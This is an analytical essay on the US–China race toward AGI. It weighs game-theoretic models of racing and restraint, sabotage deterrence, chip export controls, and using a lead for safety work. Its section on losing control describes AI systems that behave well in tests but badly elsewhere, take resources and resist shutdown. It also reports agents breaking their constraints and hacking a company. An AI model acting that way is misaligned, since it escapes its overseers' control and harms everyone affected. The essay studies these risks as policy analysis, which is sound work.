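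The upper limit of 0.50 rests on three assumptions. Sytsma assumes that automating AI research would make software progress four times as fast, that half of this progress would improve the technology that matters in his model, and that a quarter of the speed-up would stay with the leader instead of spreading to its rival. If only an eighth stayed with the leader, the limit would be about 0.26. Researchers have little evidence on that share, although much of the dispute depends on it.

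He also tested whether the follower could stop a growing lead once the leader had five times the follower's income. One policy, "full-stack denial", slows the leader's research, restricts its hardware and reduces how much it learns from using AI. Another, "ecosystem containment", mainly limits how widely other countries use the leader's AI. The table shows how often each policy kept the gap below a hundredfold for the full 20 years.

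| Policy | Strength | Averted with self-improving AI | Averted without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full-stack denial | Weak | 3.0% | 30.1% |
| Full-stack denial | Medium | 6.2% | 67.5% |
| Full-stack denial | Strong | 11.5% | 92.8% |
| Ecosystem containment | Strong | 0.8% | 19.3% |

Denial does little against self-improving AI because even strong denial lowers λx by only 0.06. If λx starts at 0.30, it falls to 0.24, and the technology gap still reinforces itself. In the flywheel scenario with binding hardware, strong denial changes the comparison from 0.09 against 0.02 to about 0.044 against 0.042, so the lead almost stops growing. However, the 92.8 percent figure comes from only about 80 runs and assumes that a country with a fifth of its rival's income could still impose such severe restrictions.

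Acting earlier helped. When the follower began strong denial at a smaller gap, it averted about a quarter of the hundredfold gaps that involved self-improving AI. Sytsma concludes that early action helps more than stronger action later, although with strong denial and no self-improving AI, a moderate delay made little difference. The percentages don't measure how well American limits on selling chips to China work, because those limits are a leader restraining a follower, and these results are for a follower restraining a leader.

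The model also leaves out allies and loss of control over AI, and it lets the follower respond only in ways Sytsma specified. It assumes AI can replace human workers in every task. Sytsma relaxes this assumption in a separate appendix and finds that a decisive economic advantage remains possible, though its timing would probably change. Most importantly, the model tracks income, not military power, which even a very rich country would have to build.

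### The sceptics and the replies to them

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that the first country to build AI as capable as people would gain a decisive strategic advantage. They picture progress as a series of capability levels. A country at level 30 might be able to dominate a rival at level 15 but not one at level 29. Whether the leader can dominate would then depend on how many levels ahead it is, not on whether it reaches some special level first.

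The faster progress is, the more levels a lead of a given length contains. If developers climb one level every two months, a six-month lead equals 3 levels. For a six-month lead to equal 15 levels, the leader would have to climb one level every 12 days, five times as fast. Supporters of the dominance doctrine expect at least that much acceleration once AI does the research. Someone who expects the pace only to double would expect a lead of 6 levels, and might reasonably doubt that it was decisive.

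Whether an AI lead can grow by itself therefore depends largely on whether improvements get harder to find as AI advances. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite Miles Brundage and a co-author, who point to diminishing returns from adding computing power and data, which make the frontier harder to advance than to catch up with. But Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum concede that better algorithms might escape this limit, because each new model could find a more efficient way to train the next. They cite the philosopher David Thorstad for a sceptical analysis of such an intelligence explosion, and Cameron Kirk-Giannini and Tom Davidson for a reply. The two sides could test their views by measurement, using Cunningham and colleagues' threshold of 15 percent a point.

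A second doubt is whether a country could quickly turn AI into military power. Jeffrey Ding and Allan Dafoe think this rather unlikely, judging by earlier general-purpose technologies. Military strength depends partly on large numbers of weapons such as drones, and robotics has advanced more slowly than software. A country whose AI designed a much better drone would still need factories to build a million of them.

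Amadori and colleagues report the reply that AI could automate the factories as well. Aschenbrenner imagined robot factories making thousands of interceptors for each enemy missile. Supporters of the doctrine also expect new weapons of mass destruction, swarms of coordinated drones and cyberattacks that could disable a rival's ability to retaliate. All of these except the cyberattacks would take time to build even with very capable AI, and a follower only six months behind could begin building them too.

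The follower might also steal the leader's model. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum report that AI companies are at level 2 or 3 on a common five-level scale of security, while keeping out the best-resourced governments takes level 5. Companies could not reach that level within a few months. A stolen model would soon be out of date. If capability doubled every month, the model would be only an eighth as capable as the leader's best after three months. But if the stolen model could do AI research, the follower could use it to develop better models, and how fast it fell behind would depend only on its shortage of chips.

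A follower that could neither copy nor steal the leader's technology might turn to force. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think a government that expected the leader to gain a decisive advantage would have strong reasons to sabotage or even bomb the leader's data centres, and that the leader could not reliably prevent this. The leader could spread out its data centres or threaten to retaliate, but a threat may not deter a government that expects to lose its independence anyway. A leader that convincingly claims its advantage will soon be permanent also gives its rivals more reason to attack before then.

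## Does relative power justify racing?

Even if an AI lead could grow until rivals could not catch up, step 4 would still require that racing leave a state better off than the alternatives. Whether it does depends on how the rival acts. A state that races against a restrained rival may pull ahead, but if both race, they may take on all the dangers of racing without either gaining a lead.

### A game of racing and restraint

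States A and B are both trying to develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most or all of the mental work people do. Each can either race, neglecting safety to go faster, or restrain itself. The table lists A's payoff first, then B's.

| | B restrains itself | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains itself** | 4, 4 | 1, 3 |
| **A races** | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |

If A cares only about its own payoff, its best choice is to do whatever B does. If B holds back, A gets 4 by holding back and 3 by racing. If B races, A gets 2 by racing and 1 by holding back. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after a story about two hunters who can catch a stag only by working together, but who will each chase a rabbit instead if they doubt the other. With these payoffs, A should hold back if it thinks B is more than 50 percent likely to do the same.

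Grieco's coefficient k, a state's sensitivity to the gap between its payoff and its rival's, turns the stag hunt into a prisoner's dilemma once k exceeds 0.5. A now values racing alone at 3 + 2k, which is then more than the 4 it would get if neither raced, so it does best by racing whatever B does. The same holds for B, so both race and each gets 2 when both could have had 4.

A strong enough concern for relative power can therefore make states race, but it doesn't make mutual racing better than mutual restraint. A state that cared only about the gap in power would rank the two equally, because the gap is zero in both. Real states also care about their own losses, so if racing harms both sides even slightly, they should prefer mutual restraint, provided each can be sure the other will hold back.

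*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), written for RAND, analyses a more general version of this game. The country that develops AGI first gets a prize F, and the other gets a smaller prize S. If both move at the same speed, each has an even chance of coming first. If only one accelerates, the slower country's chance drops to x. Acceleration by either country reduces both countries' payoffs by c, which represents the harm from misuse, loss of control and war between great powers. The payoffs in the table above result if F is 6, S is 2, x is 25 percent and c is 2.

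By accelerating alone, a country raises its expected prize by

g = (0.5 − x)(F − S)

but also pays c. Abraham and colleagues show that the game is a prisoner's dilemma if g is larger than c. If g is smaller, both mutual restraint and mutual acceleration are stable, as in the stag hunt. In the example, g is 1 and c is 2.

Grieco's term fits into this model easily. Accelerating alone adds g to a country's expected prize and takes g from its rival's, so it shifts the gap by 2g. The cost c takes the same amount from both and leaves the gap unchanged. A country should therefore hold back if it thinks the chance that its rival will do so is greater than

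(1 + 2k) × g / c

If this comes to more than 100 percent, no assurance is enough. The table shows how sure a country has to be when g is 1.

| Shared cost of racing (c) | k = 0 | k = 0.5 | k = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | No assurance is enough | No assurance is enough | No assurance is enough |
| 2 | 50% | 100% | No assurance is enough |
| 4 | 25% | 50% | 75% |
| 8 | 13% | 25% | 38% |

At k = 0.5, a country needs twice as much assurance as it does at k = 0, but doubling the shared loss brings the required assurance back down. Two people can therefore agree on how much relative power matters and still disagree about racing because they disagree about the danger.

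Governments can also disagree about the danger, although Abraham and colleagues assume that they don't. A government that thinks the danger is negligible will race, and the other government then does best by racing too, however dangerous it considers the race.

That last result also depends on the assumption that the first country to accelerate causes the whole shared cost and a second adds nothing to it. If the cost instead rose from 2 when one country raced to 3.5 when both did, a country facing a racing rival would get 0.5 by joining in and 1 by holding back. It would then do best to hold back whatever its rival did.

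Whether restraint is stable also depends on how soon AGI is likely to arrive. In another version of the RAND model, AGI may arrive in any round, and until it does both countries earn something from ordinary AI. Suppose g exceeds c by 1, so that a single round would be a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose also that mutual restraint earns each country 0.2 a year more than racing alone would, perhaps because customers trust its products. If both countries stick to the policies they choose at the start, restraint is stable as long as the chance of AGI arriving in a given year is below about 17 percent. Governments would therefore find restraint easiest to maintain while AGI seems far off, when they may also see the least need for it.

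In *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, Root (2026) is more pessimistic about repeated play. In his first model, the United States and China would both grow fastest by cooperating, but they sabotage each other instead. Repeating the game makes the competition worse, as does adding "wonder weapons" or the option of striking first. Cooperation becomes possible only when he adds dangers that accumulate for both sides, such as misuse and misalignment.

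### A rival that may not hold back

The best case for racing is that, although mutual restraint would be better, a state can never be sure enough that its rival will hold back. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma*, a post from 2026, rejects this conclusion but quotes two writers who defend it well. Aschenbrenner thought that any arms-control agreement would be unstable, because a state could easily break out of it and gain a permanent lead. Hunter Ash argued that nuclear deterrence is a poor guide, because a nuclear state that never fires first can still retaliate, while a state that has refrained from building superintelligence has no way to retaliate once its rival switches one on.

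Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, oppose racing but show how a rational government could choose it. In their example, the United States is about to develop superintelligence and estimates a 10 percent chance of losing control of it. It also estimates a 20 percent chance that China will develop superintelligence if the United States stops. If American leaders think Chinese dominance would be as bad as losing control, racing halves the risk of disaster.

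If China also had a 10 percent chance of losing control, racing would remain the better choice even if Chinese dominance were somewhat less bad, as long as it was at least 44 percent as bad as a loss of control. But the 20 percent chance depends partly on what the United States does. If an agreement lowered it to 8 percent, stopping would be safer even if Chinese dominance were as bad as a loss of control.

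How much it matters that second place may be irreversible depends on what restraint means. In the RAND model, restraint is a slower race, which one country still wins. If coming second were worth −10 instead of 2, g would rise from 1 to 4, well above the shared cost of 2, and both countries would accelerate. In *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma*, restraint means that nobody builds superintelligence, so mutual restraint has no loser. Building it alone then pays only if the chance of losing control is below

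W / (W + D)

where W is the value of winning and D is the harm from losing control. If that harm is nine times as large as the prize, the threshold is 10 percent. It doesn't depend on how bad it would be to lose to the rival.

However, the fear of losing does affect how much a state must trust its rival before holding back. Suppose the chance of losing control is 25 percent and the harm is again nine times the prize. If defeat would be as bad as victory would be good, a state should hold back if it thinks its rival is at least 33 percent likely to do so. If defeat would be five times as bad, the threshold rises to 60 percent. Aschenbrenner's fear is therefore a good reason to demand strong evidence of a rival's restraint, but not to give up on restraint.

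Second place may also be less permanent than he feared. Mateusz, in a post written at the research group Convergence Analysis, points out that the United States was far stronger than its opponents in Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq and still failed to impose the outcome it wanted. China is much stronger than any of those opponents. Mateusz also separates gaining a larger lead from being better off, which supporters of racing tend to treat as the same thing. The United States could finish a race further ahead of China than it started and still be worse off than if neither had raced.

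Another argument for speed doesn't depend on winning. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Sarah Kreps argues that the most dangerous period is before AGI arrives, when governments can only guess what their rivals have and are likely to miscalculate. She argues that a fast and open race would shorten that period. Miles Brundage replies in the same collection that speed itself is the danger, because competitors cut corners on safety and security. Kreps's argument also holds only if the race is open as well as fast, but governments that think they are competing for military dominance have strong reasons to hide their progress.

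### When rivals respond

A state gains little by racing if its rival can easily keep up. In the RAND model, if a country that doesn't accelerate still has a 45 percent chance of coming first, g falls from 1 to 0.2. With a shared cost of 2, a state with k = 0 then needs only 10 percent confidence in its rival's restraint to hold back. A slower country could have such a chance if it can steal the leader's models or copy its methods. Restraint also becomes easier if second place is worth nearly as much as first, for instance because the follower avoids the leader's mistakes.

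The rival can also speed up in response. *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* warns that when one force lets machines make more of its decisions, it can act faster, and its rival feels compelled to do the same. The essay doubts that military AI is an arms race at all, because one widely used definition requires military spending to grow by more than about 10 percent a year, and by one estimate AI research took only 0.7 percent of the Pentagon's budget in 2020. That figure is old, but the warning about speed doesn't depend on it.

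Two rival countries' militaries might each take 60 minutes to decide on a strike. If one automates and cuts this to 10 minutes, it is six times as fast as the other. Once the other does the same, neither has a relative advantage, but officers on both sides have only 10 minutes to notice a false alarm. Both countries are then less safe, even though their absolute speed has increased.

Something similar has already happened in financial markets, where automated trading has contributed to "flash crashes", in which prices suddenly swing sharply. Regulators responded with circuit breakers that temporarily halt trading. States have no regulator above them, so they would have to agree on any such mechanism themselves.

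A hurried force may also field systems that don't work. The programme developing the V-22 Osprey, a tiltrotor aircraft, was under pressure to keep to its schedule and carried out only 33 of 103 planned tests of a dangerous aerodynamic effect. In April 2000 the effect contributed to a crash that killed 19 people. The US armed forces had no rival racing them to build a tiltrotor, and they would have had even more reason to skip tests if they had.

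Competition can leave one side ahead. The political scientist Charles Glaser argues that arming can be a sensible choice even when a rival will arm in response. Similarly, a state that refuses to automate while its rival does may be slower. But an advocate of racing has to estimate the lead that will remain after the rival reacts, which may be much smaller than the initial lead.

### Preventive attack and sabotage

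Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum expect that a rival that can neither copy nor steal the leader's technology may try to stop the leader by force. Katzke and Futerman think China might attack an American superintelligence project because China would expect to lose its nuclear deterrent if the project succeeded. They think China might also hope that the war would stay limited.

They see only three ways out for the leader. Its rivals might not understand what superintelligence could do, but then there would be no race to win. The leader might hide its progress, but that would be hard because its projects would need so much electricity and so many chips. Or its rivals might think they had a good chance of winning, in which case the leader would have no time to spare for safety. In one war game about such a race, states that fell behind regularly ended up in direct military conflict with the leader.

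Rendall and colleagues doubt that a preventive attack is likely, at least for now. Many policymakers still dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and an attack might not destroy the programme. They also find it hard to imagine a nuclear state going to war with another over research that looks harmless. But they think a government might take the risk if it could see an intelligence explosion under way, just as the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba in 1962. A race would also make a crisis over Taiwan, which produces a large share of the world's advanced chips, more dangerous.

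Whether the follower should attack depends largely on how likely the attack is to stop the leader's programme. Suppose the follower sees a 30 percent chance that the leader will gain a permanent advantage, and considers that outcome as bad as a major war. An attack that carries a 10 percent risk of such a war makes sense if it has a 50 percent chance of stopping the programme, because the total risk falls to about 25 percent. If it has only a 20 percent chance, the total risk rises to about 34 percent, and the follower should not attack.

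In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang hope that the threat of sabotage could keep the peace. They describe a stand-off called mutual assured AI malfunction, in which no state makes a bid for dominance because each expects its rivals to disable the project by cyberattack or, if that fails, by bombing its data centres. In the first game, if sabotage reduced a lone racer's payoff from 3 to 2, its lead would fall from 2 to 1. A state would then race against a restrained rival only if k exceeded 2, instead of 0.5.

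Researchers dispute whether states could rely on this. Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney concluded in 2025 that mutual sabotage probably won't work, and David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute thought the scheme needed changes before it could deter anyone. Rendall and colleagues, who cite all three, say it is unclear whether cyberattacks would work. A deterrent also needs a line that both sides recognise, and nobody has agreed on how much AI research counts as a bid for dominance. States may attack ordinary commercial projects if they set the line too low, or act too late if they set it too high.

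Karl Mueller, another contributor to the collection by Kreps and colleagues, lists three ways for a leader to avert an attack. The leader can harden or hide its facilities, threaten to retaliate, or reassure its rival, for example by sharing technology. Threats to retaliate work poorly against covert sabotage because the leader may not know whom to punish. Hiding facilities may make the rival more suspicious, and sharing technology gives up some of the advantage the leader raced to get.

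### Losing control of AI

Losing control of a superintelligent system could harm both sides, unlike a war or a trade dispute, where one side's loss is often the other's gain. Rendall and colleagues (October 2026) explain that the system need not hate anyone to cause this harm. Its developers might specify its goals badly, or training might give it goals that make it behave well in tests and badly elsewhere. Almost any goal would be easier to achieve with more resources and if nobody could switch the system off. If the system took those resources or resisted being switched off, whether the country that built it was ahead would make no difference to most people.

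A race makes this more likely because it leaves less time for safety work. It also makes governments more secretive and less willing to cooperate on safety research, and favors developers who ignore the danger. The more developers there are, the more the outcome depends on the least careful of them, a problem called the unilateralist's curse. If each developer has a 5 percent chance of wrongly thinking a dangerous system safe, the chance that at least one makes this mistake is about 10 percent with two developers and 40 percent with ten.

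Nobody has a reliable estimate of the overall risk. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers that Rendall and colleagues cite, 40 percent saw at least an even chance that power-seeking AI would emerge by 2043, but such a system would not necessarily be superintelligent or beyond control. Rendall and colleagues also point to AI systems that have knowingly broken rules meant to constrain them, citing reports on the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents hacked the AI company Hugging Face. Such incidents show that current systems have this problem, but not how likely it is to lead to catastrophe. Fearon objects that nobody can usefully define a superintelligence that people cannot yet conceive of. Rendall and colleagues reply that being hard to conceive of, as viruses once were, does not make a threat improbable.

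Katzke and Futerman argue, without relying on an estimate, that the assumptions that make winning the race so valuable also increase the danger to every side. Supporters of racing assume that superintelligence could defeat a great power's armed forces, but a system that powerful would also be extremely dangerous if it escaped control. Supporters usually also assume that progress will be very fast, since otherwise rivals would catch up, but fast progress leaves developers less time to work out how to control each new system.

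In the RAND model's terms, the prize (g) and the danger (c) tend to rise together. If both become five times as large, a country needs the same assurance about its rival as before. To justify a race, its supporters have to show that the prize grows faster than the danger, not just that the prize is large.

They can reply, as Aschenbrenner did, that a leader could use part of its lead to make AI safe. That would be a good argument if the leader did so, but a leader whose rival is close behind has little time for it, and Rendall and colleagues note that the Trump administration has shown little concern about alignment.

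Winning could harm the winner's own citizens too. Katzke and Futerman warn that the few people who controlled a superintelligence could overpower their own country's institutions as well as its enemies, making a successful coup much more likely. A race would make this harder to prevent, because the government would have to build the system quickly and in secret. An American government that raced to protect democracy from China might therefore put American democracy at risk.

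Even rivals have a reason to help each other prevent a loss of control, because both would suffer from one. During the Cold War, the United States shared information with the Soviet Union about permissive action links, devices that stop people from using nuclear weapons without authorisation. Rendall and colleagues think that governments should share solutions to the alignment problem for the same reason. But these solutions may be riskier to share than permissive action links, because a method that makes AI more reliable could also make it a better weapon.

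### Whether China is racing

Many supporters of racing say that China will race whatever the United States does. Chinese policy documents give this claim only limited support. The State Council's *Deepening the Implementation of the "Artificial Intelligence+" Initiative*, released in August 2025, calls for nearly every industry to adopt AI between 2025 and 2035. KrASIA's *China's roadmap to integrate AI across its economy through 2035* lists the initiative's targets for the use of AI agents and smart devices as more than 70 percent by 2027 and more than 90 percent by 2030. The initiative doesn't refer directly to AGI, and Xi Jinping didn't mention AGI at a special Politburo session on AI in 2025, according to a copy of the newsletter High Capacity on the site Personal Learnings.

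The next Five-Year Plan did mention AGI. *China declares AGI development to be a part of 5-year plan*, a post from 2026, translates a line in which the government promises to "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence". Trivium China's *15th Five-Year Plan puts AI at center of digital economy agenda* (2026) calls the plan the first consequential national policy document to mention AGI, though High Capacity found a passing reference to the theory of AGI in a plan from 2017. The line is less than half a sentence in a document of about 140 pages. A reader commented on the post that the Chinese phrase is ambiguous and can also mean general-purpose AI, which would include today's chatbots.

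Some analysts think such readings underestimate Beijing. The Jamestown Foundation's *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing's AI Strategy* (October 2025) argues that China is pursuing AGI and wide adoption of AI at the same time. The state builds computing centres, funds research and sets standards, and expects companies such as Alibaba and ByteDance to turn breakthroughs into products. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, has called AGI a certainty and superintelligence the ultimate goal. A 2026 article in The Wire China also rejects the idea that China's focus on economic uses means it isn't interested in AGI, pointing to the strength of Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2.

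The Wire China had published the opposite view a year earlier in *China isn’t racing to artificial general intelligence — but U.S. companies are* (2025), which called the story of an escalating race to AGI powerful but misleading. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* takes a position between the two. It finds that Chinese companies are rushing to build world-class models, but compete mainly on efficiency, adoption and putting AI into physical machines. It treats Wu and DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, as exceptions because they talk about AGI as a turning point.

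Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh goes furthest in rejecting the idea that China is racing to superintelligence and lasting dominance. In a passage that Rendall and colleagues quote, he concludes that this story is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". He thinks some of them believe it, while others may be exaggerating the threat. American technology companies do much of the lobbying and stand to gain from lighter regulation, though that interest doesn't make the claim false.

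Rendall and colleagues add that neither China nor the United States shows the secrecy and tight control of technology that marked the nuclear arms race. Chinese developers publish many of their best models, which they would be unlikely to do if they were seeking a secret military advantage. The United States has loosened its limits on selling advanced chips to China.

On this evidence, China's government mainly wants to spread AI through its economy, while some of its leading companies also want to build superintelligence. Nothing here shows a state project to build it before the United States does. Public documents would not reveal a secret programme, though, and with Chinese companies only about half a year behind, the government could change its goals quickly.

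An American race for AGI might prompt China to race too. In 2024 a US congressional commission recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI. According to Mateusz, the journalist Garrison Lovely pointed out that the commission cited no evidence that China was seeking AGI to gain a decisive advantage. If Washington adopted the plan and Beijing responded with its own, the commission would have helped to start a race that it wanted the US to win.

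Whether the United States should race depends less on China's present aims than on whether China would hold back if the United States did. Someone might read the evidence as a 70 percent chance that China would. With g at 1 and a shared cost of 2, the United States should then hold back only if its k is below 0.2. With a shared cost of 4, it should hold back if its k is below 0.9. Washington's view of the danger can therefore affect the decision as much as its view of Chinese intentions.

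A government that remains unsure can also prepare for both possibilities. Frelinger and Mueller (2026) propose in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* that the United States concentrate on avoiding disaster however AI develops. It would make its AI industry harder to disrupt and build defences against a rival's AI-enabled forces, without trying to win the race or slow it down. If this worked, coming second would do the United States less harm, so it would have less reason to race even if China did.

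## Keeping, spending or freezing a lead

A government that is ahead in AI can slow its rival, speed up its own progress, give up some of its lead to make its AI safer, or agree with its rival that both will slow down. It can also combine these policies. Rendall and colleagues quote Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, on the importance of "actions that accelerate American innovation and slow geopolitical rivals".

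Suppose the leader has 100 units of AI capability and the follower has 50, and both double every four months, which is scaling01's estimate of the recent pace in software work. The follower is then four months behind. The table shows how much capability each would have after a year under a simple version of each policy.

| Policy | Leader | Follower | Ratio | Leader's position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
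| No new policy | 800 | 400 | 2 | 4 months ahead |
| Slow the rival, so that it doubles every 6 months | 800 | 200 | 4 | 8 months ahead |
| Speed up at home, doubling every 3 months | 1,600 | 400 | 4 | 6 months ahead |
| Speed up at home, and the rival does the same | 1,600 | 800 | 2 | 3 months ahead |
| Pause alone for the year | 100 | 400 | 0.25 | 8 months behind |
| Both halve their growth rates | 283 | 141 | 2 | 8 months ahead |
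| Both stop at 120 | 120 | 120 | 1 | Level |

Slowing the rival improves the leader's relative position as much as speeding up does. It avoids making the leader's own AI more capable and possibly harder to control, but it doesn't make that AI any safer. If the main danger is that the world's most advanced system escapes control, only a joint slowdown would delay that much.

### Slowing the rival

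Until 2022, American policy was to stay a couple of generations ahead of China in advanced chips. That September Jake Sullivan, President Joe Biden's national security adviser, said this was no longer enough and that the country should keep as large a lead as it could. A month later the Commerce Department restricted sales to China of the most advanced AI chips and the tools for making them. Nvidia designed slower chips that stayed within the limits, and in October 2023 the department tightened the limits.

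President Trump partly returned to the older approach. In late 2025 he agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese buyers. According to Business Today's *Trump admin cleared 272,000 AI chips for Chinese tech giants*, a January 2026 rule let officials approve sales case by case, with the US government taking 25 percent of the revenue. The H200 is two generations behind Nvidia's newest line. Trump has suggested that the United States could sell China chips from Blackwell, the generation in between, in two or three years, according to CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026). Selling each generation once it is old enough would keep China a fixed distance behind, which Sullivan thought was not enough.

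By 11 May 2026, officials had approved the sale of 879,868 H200s and comparable AMD chips to companies with Chinese ties. That was about a quarter of the 3.4 million that Nvidia and AMD had asked to sell, according to Associated Press' *Treasury Secretary Says No Further Restrictions are Needed for Nvidia Chip Exports* (2026). Tencent could buy 150,000 chips, and Alibaba could buy 75,000 of the roughly 950,000 it had sought. The Pentagon now lists both companies as having ties to the Chinese military.

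Far fewer chips reached China. AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026) reports that Jeffrey Kessler, a senior Commerce official, told Congress in July that H200 exports had been "minimal". In the three months to October, Nvidia earned $2.4 billion from H200 sales to China, which would be about 80,000 chips if each cost $30,000. Nvidia has since stopped these shipments, including ones the government had already approved.

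The newest American controls cover rented computing power. Under a rule that the Commerce Department released on 16 November 2026, a supplier needs a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre that gives Chinese-owned companies access to more than a set amount of computing power. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) cites an estimate that the threshold equals about 750 H100 or H200 chips. By May, the department had already approved the sale of about 150,000 chips, 200 times that number, to Tencent.

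National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that a customer cannot avoid the threshold by splitting its work across linked data centres. The rule also covers chips already abroad if their owner later rents them to Chinese companies above the threshold. Suppliers now generally need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the department sees a high risk that buyers will pass them on.

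**The case for controls.** A given number of chips changes the smaller side's total much more than the larger side's. 80,000 Hours estimated that the United States has 16 times China's computing power. At that ratio, chips equal to half of China's total would add 3 percent to the American total or 50 percent to the Chinese one. The ratio would be 16.5 to one if American companies kept those chips and 10.7 to one if China got them. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent thinks China's own chips are "probably many years behind", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. If so, China cannot quickly replace the chips that controls withhold.

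Smuggling weakens the controls but doesn't make them useless, since smuggled chips are harder to get in large numbers. Jensen Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive in November amid a scandal over his ties to a former executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents computing power to Chinese firms. On 1 December he conceded under oath that some Nvidia chips had been diverted to China, according to The Business Times' *Nvidia's scandal gives US Congress the mandate to lock in export controls*. He said Nvidia had obeyed the law and had never knowingly sold restricted chips to a customer it expected to divert them.

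One argument against chip export controls is that they cost American companies sales. The H200 brought in only about 2 percent of Nvidia's data-centre revenue in the three months to October, but the 3.4 million chips that Nvidia and AMD wanted to sell would have been worth about $100 billion at $30,000 each. Huang also argues that keeping Nvidia out of China gives Huawei a protected home market where it can grow and improve its chips. *Washington uses Nvidia's Huang as political leverage to expand tech restrictions* (2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, quotes experts who likewise say that tighter controls speed up the development of Chinese alternatives. Nvidia and the Chinese government would both benefit if Washington believed this argument, but it could still be right.

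China's response to the H200 suggests that selling it American chips would not keep it dependent on them. After Washington allowed the sales, Beijing still required case-by-case import licences. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reports that the first deliveries went to ByteDance and Tencent, and that most of the chips each company could buy had to stay outside mainland China. Chinese chips had already taken much of the market, and Bessent attributes the small number of H200 orders to China's efforts to build its own. But earlier American controls may have contributed to this policy, because a country that has lost a supplier once has good reason not to depend on it again.

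A rival needs time to replace the imports it loses, so controls can weaken it at first and strengthen it later. Suppose China imports 60 units of chips every year and makes 40 this year, with its own output growing by 20 percent a year. If the United States stops the imports, Chinese factories have the market to themselves, and their output grows by 40 percent a year. China then gets 56 units next year instead of 108, but after four years it gets 154 instead of 143. If output grew by 25 percent instead of 40, China would need eight years to get more chips than it would have with imports. Controls therefore make most sense to someone who expects the next few years of AI development to matter most.

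Congress may take some of these decisions away from the president. The AI Overwatch Act would let Congress block licences for advanced chips, much as it can block arms sales. The Chip Security Act would require location tracking in advanced processors, and the Match Act would press American allies to stop servicing the machines that Chinese chipmakers use. Lawmakers could attach such measures to the annual defence bill, and Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026) suggests that Trump may have to bargain. Bessent said on 20 November that no further restrictions were needed.

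### Moving faster at home

The Trump administration has mainly tried to speed up American AI by removing rules. At the Paris AI summit in February 2025, Vice President Vance warned that too much regulation could kill the industry just as it was taking off. That May the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on state AI regulation, but the ban did not become law.

Abiri objects that deregulation trades permanent safety for temporary speed. Suppose dropping a safety rule gives the United States four more months of lead, and being ahead is worth 30 units a year. The country gains 10 units from the extra lead, but it loses 20 if going without the rule causes 1 unit of expected harm a year for 20 years. The extra lead would have to last eight months for the country to break even.

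He sorts the harms by when they might arrive, using a framework from Amodei's 2023 testimony to the US Senate. Cyberattacks and mass-produced misinformation come first. Later, AI models could help groups with modest resources make biological weapons, and eventually developers could lose control of AGI.

Abiri's argument is strongest for irreversible decisions. A government that drops a reporting requirement can restore it the next year, but it cannot recall a dangerous model once people have downloaded it. The argument is weaker if an AI lead helps its holder extend that lead, because a few extra months could then have lasting value too.

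He also doubts that rules slow developers much. He cites a 2017 review by Antoine Dechezleprêtre and Misato Sato, which found that environmental rules generally had small effects on competitiveness and could encourage cleaner technology. That evidence may not apply to AI, where even a small delay matters because the lead is only four months. If American companies had to spend a month testing each model before release and Chinese companies did not, the American lead in released models would fall from four months to three. But the American companies could still use their new models for research during that month, so the rule would delay customers' access more than it would delay the next model's development.

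Wider and faster use is often a better way to gain relative power. In the earlier military example, supplying units with new models sooner gained the United States 17 months, far more than its whole lead in models. A rival can steal a model in a day, but retraining its own headquarters would take much longer. Much of the delay in supplying units may come from contracts and approvals unrelated to safety. A government could remove those and keep its tests, although Hegseth's new board can waive any requirement not set by statute, including tests.

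### Spending the lead on safety

Aschenbrenner wanted the United States to spend part of its lead on making AI safe, and in September 2026 Amodei called for an extra year or two. The current American lead is too short for the United States to take that much time and stay ahead if China keeps going.

If the leader stops and its rival continues at the same speed, each month of pause shortens the lead by a month. If a leader that is four months ahead pauses for 12 months, its rival catches up after four months and is eight months ahead when the leader resumes. The table shows the same calculation for 80,000 Hours' estimate of the current lead (6.5 months) and for ChinaTalk's estimate of what the lead would be if Chinese developers could not follow American ones (about 13.5 months).

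| Lead before the pause | After a 3-month pause | After a 12-month pause | After a 24-month pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 1 month ahead | 8 months behind | 20 months behind |
| 6.5 months | 3.5 months ahead | 5.5 months behind | 17.5 months behind |
| 13.5 months | 10.5 months ahead | 1.5 months ahead | 10.5 months behind |

The follower would probably slow down once it had nobody to follow. If it worked at half speed after catching up, a leader that began four months ahead and paused for a year would still end up four months behind, rather than eight.

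Preventing distillation and theft could therefore give the leader time for safety work. A leader 13.5 months ahead would be able to pause for a full year and still be six weeks ahead. Chip controls could also help by slowing the follower during the pause. Someone who wants to slow down for safety may therefore support them for a different reason than someone who wants to win.

The leader can also spend its lead gradually. If it moved a fifth of its researchers and chips to safety work, and this slowed its progress by a fifth, it would lose 2.4 months of lead a year, so a four-month lead would last 20 months. The leader might do better to save some of its lead for the end, when its researchers could study the system they were worried about instead of guessing what it would be like.

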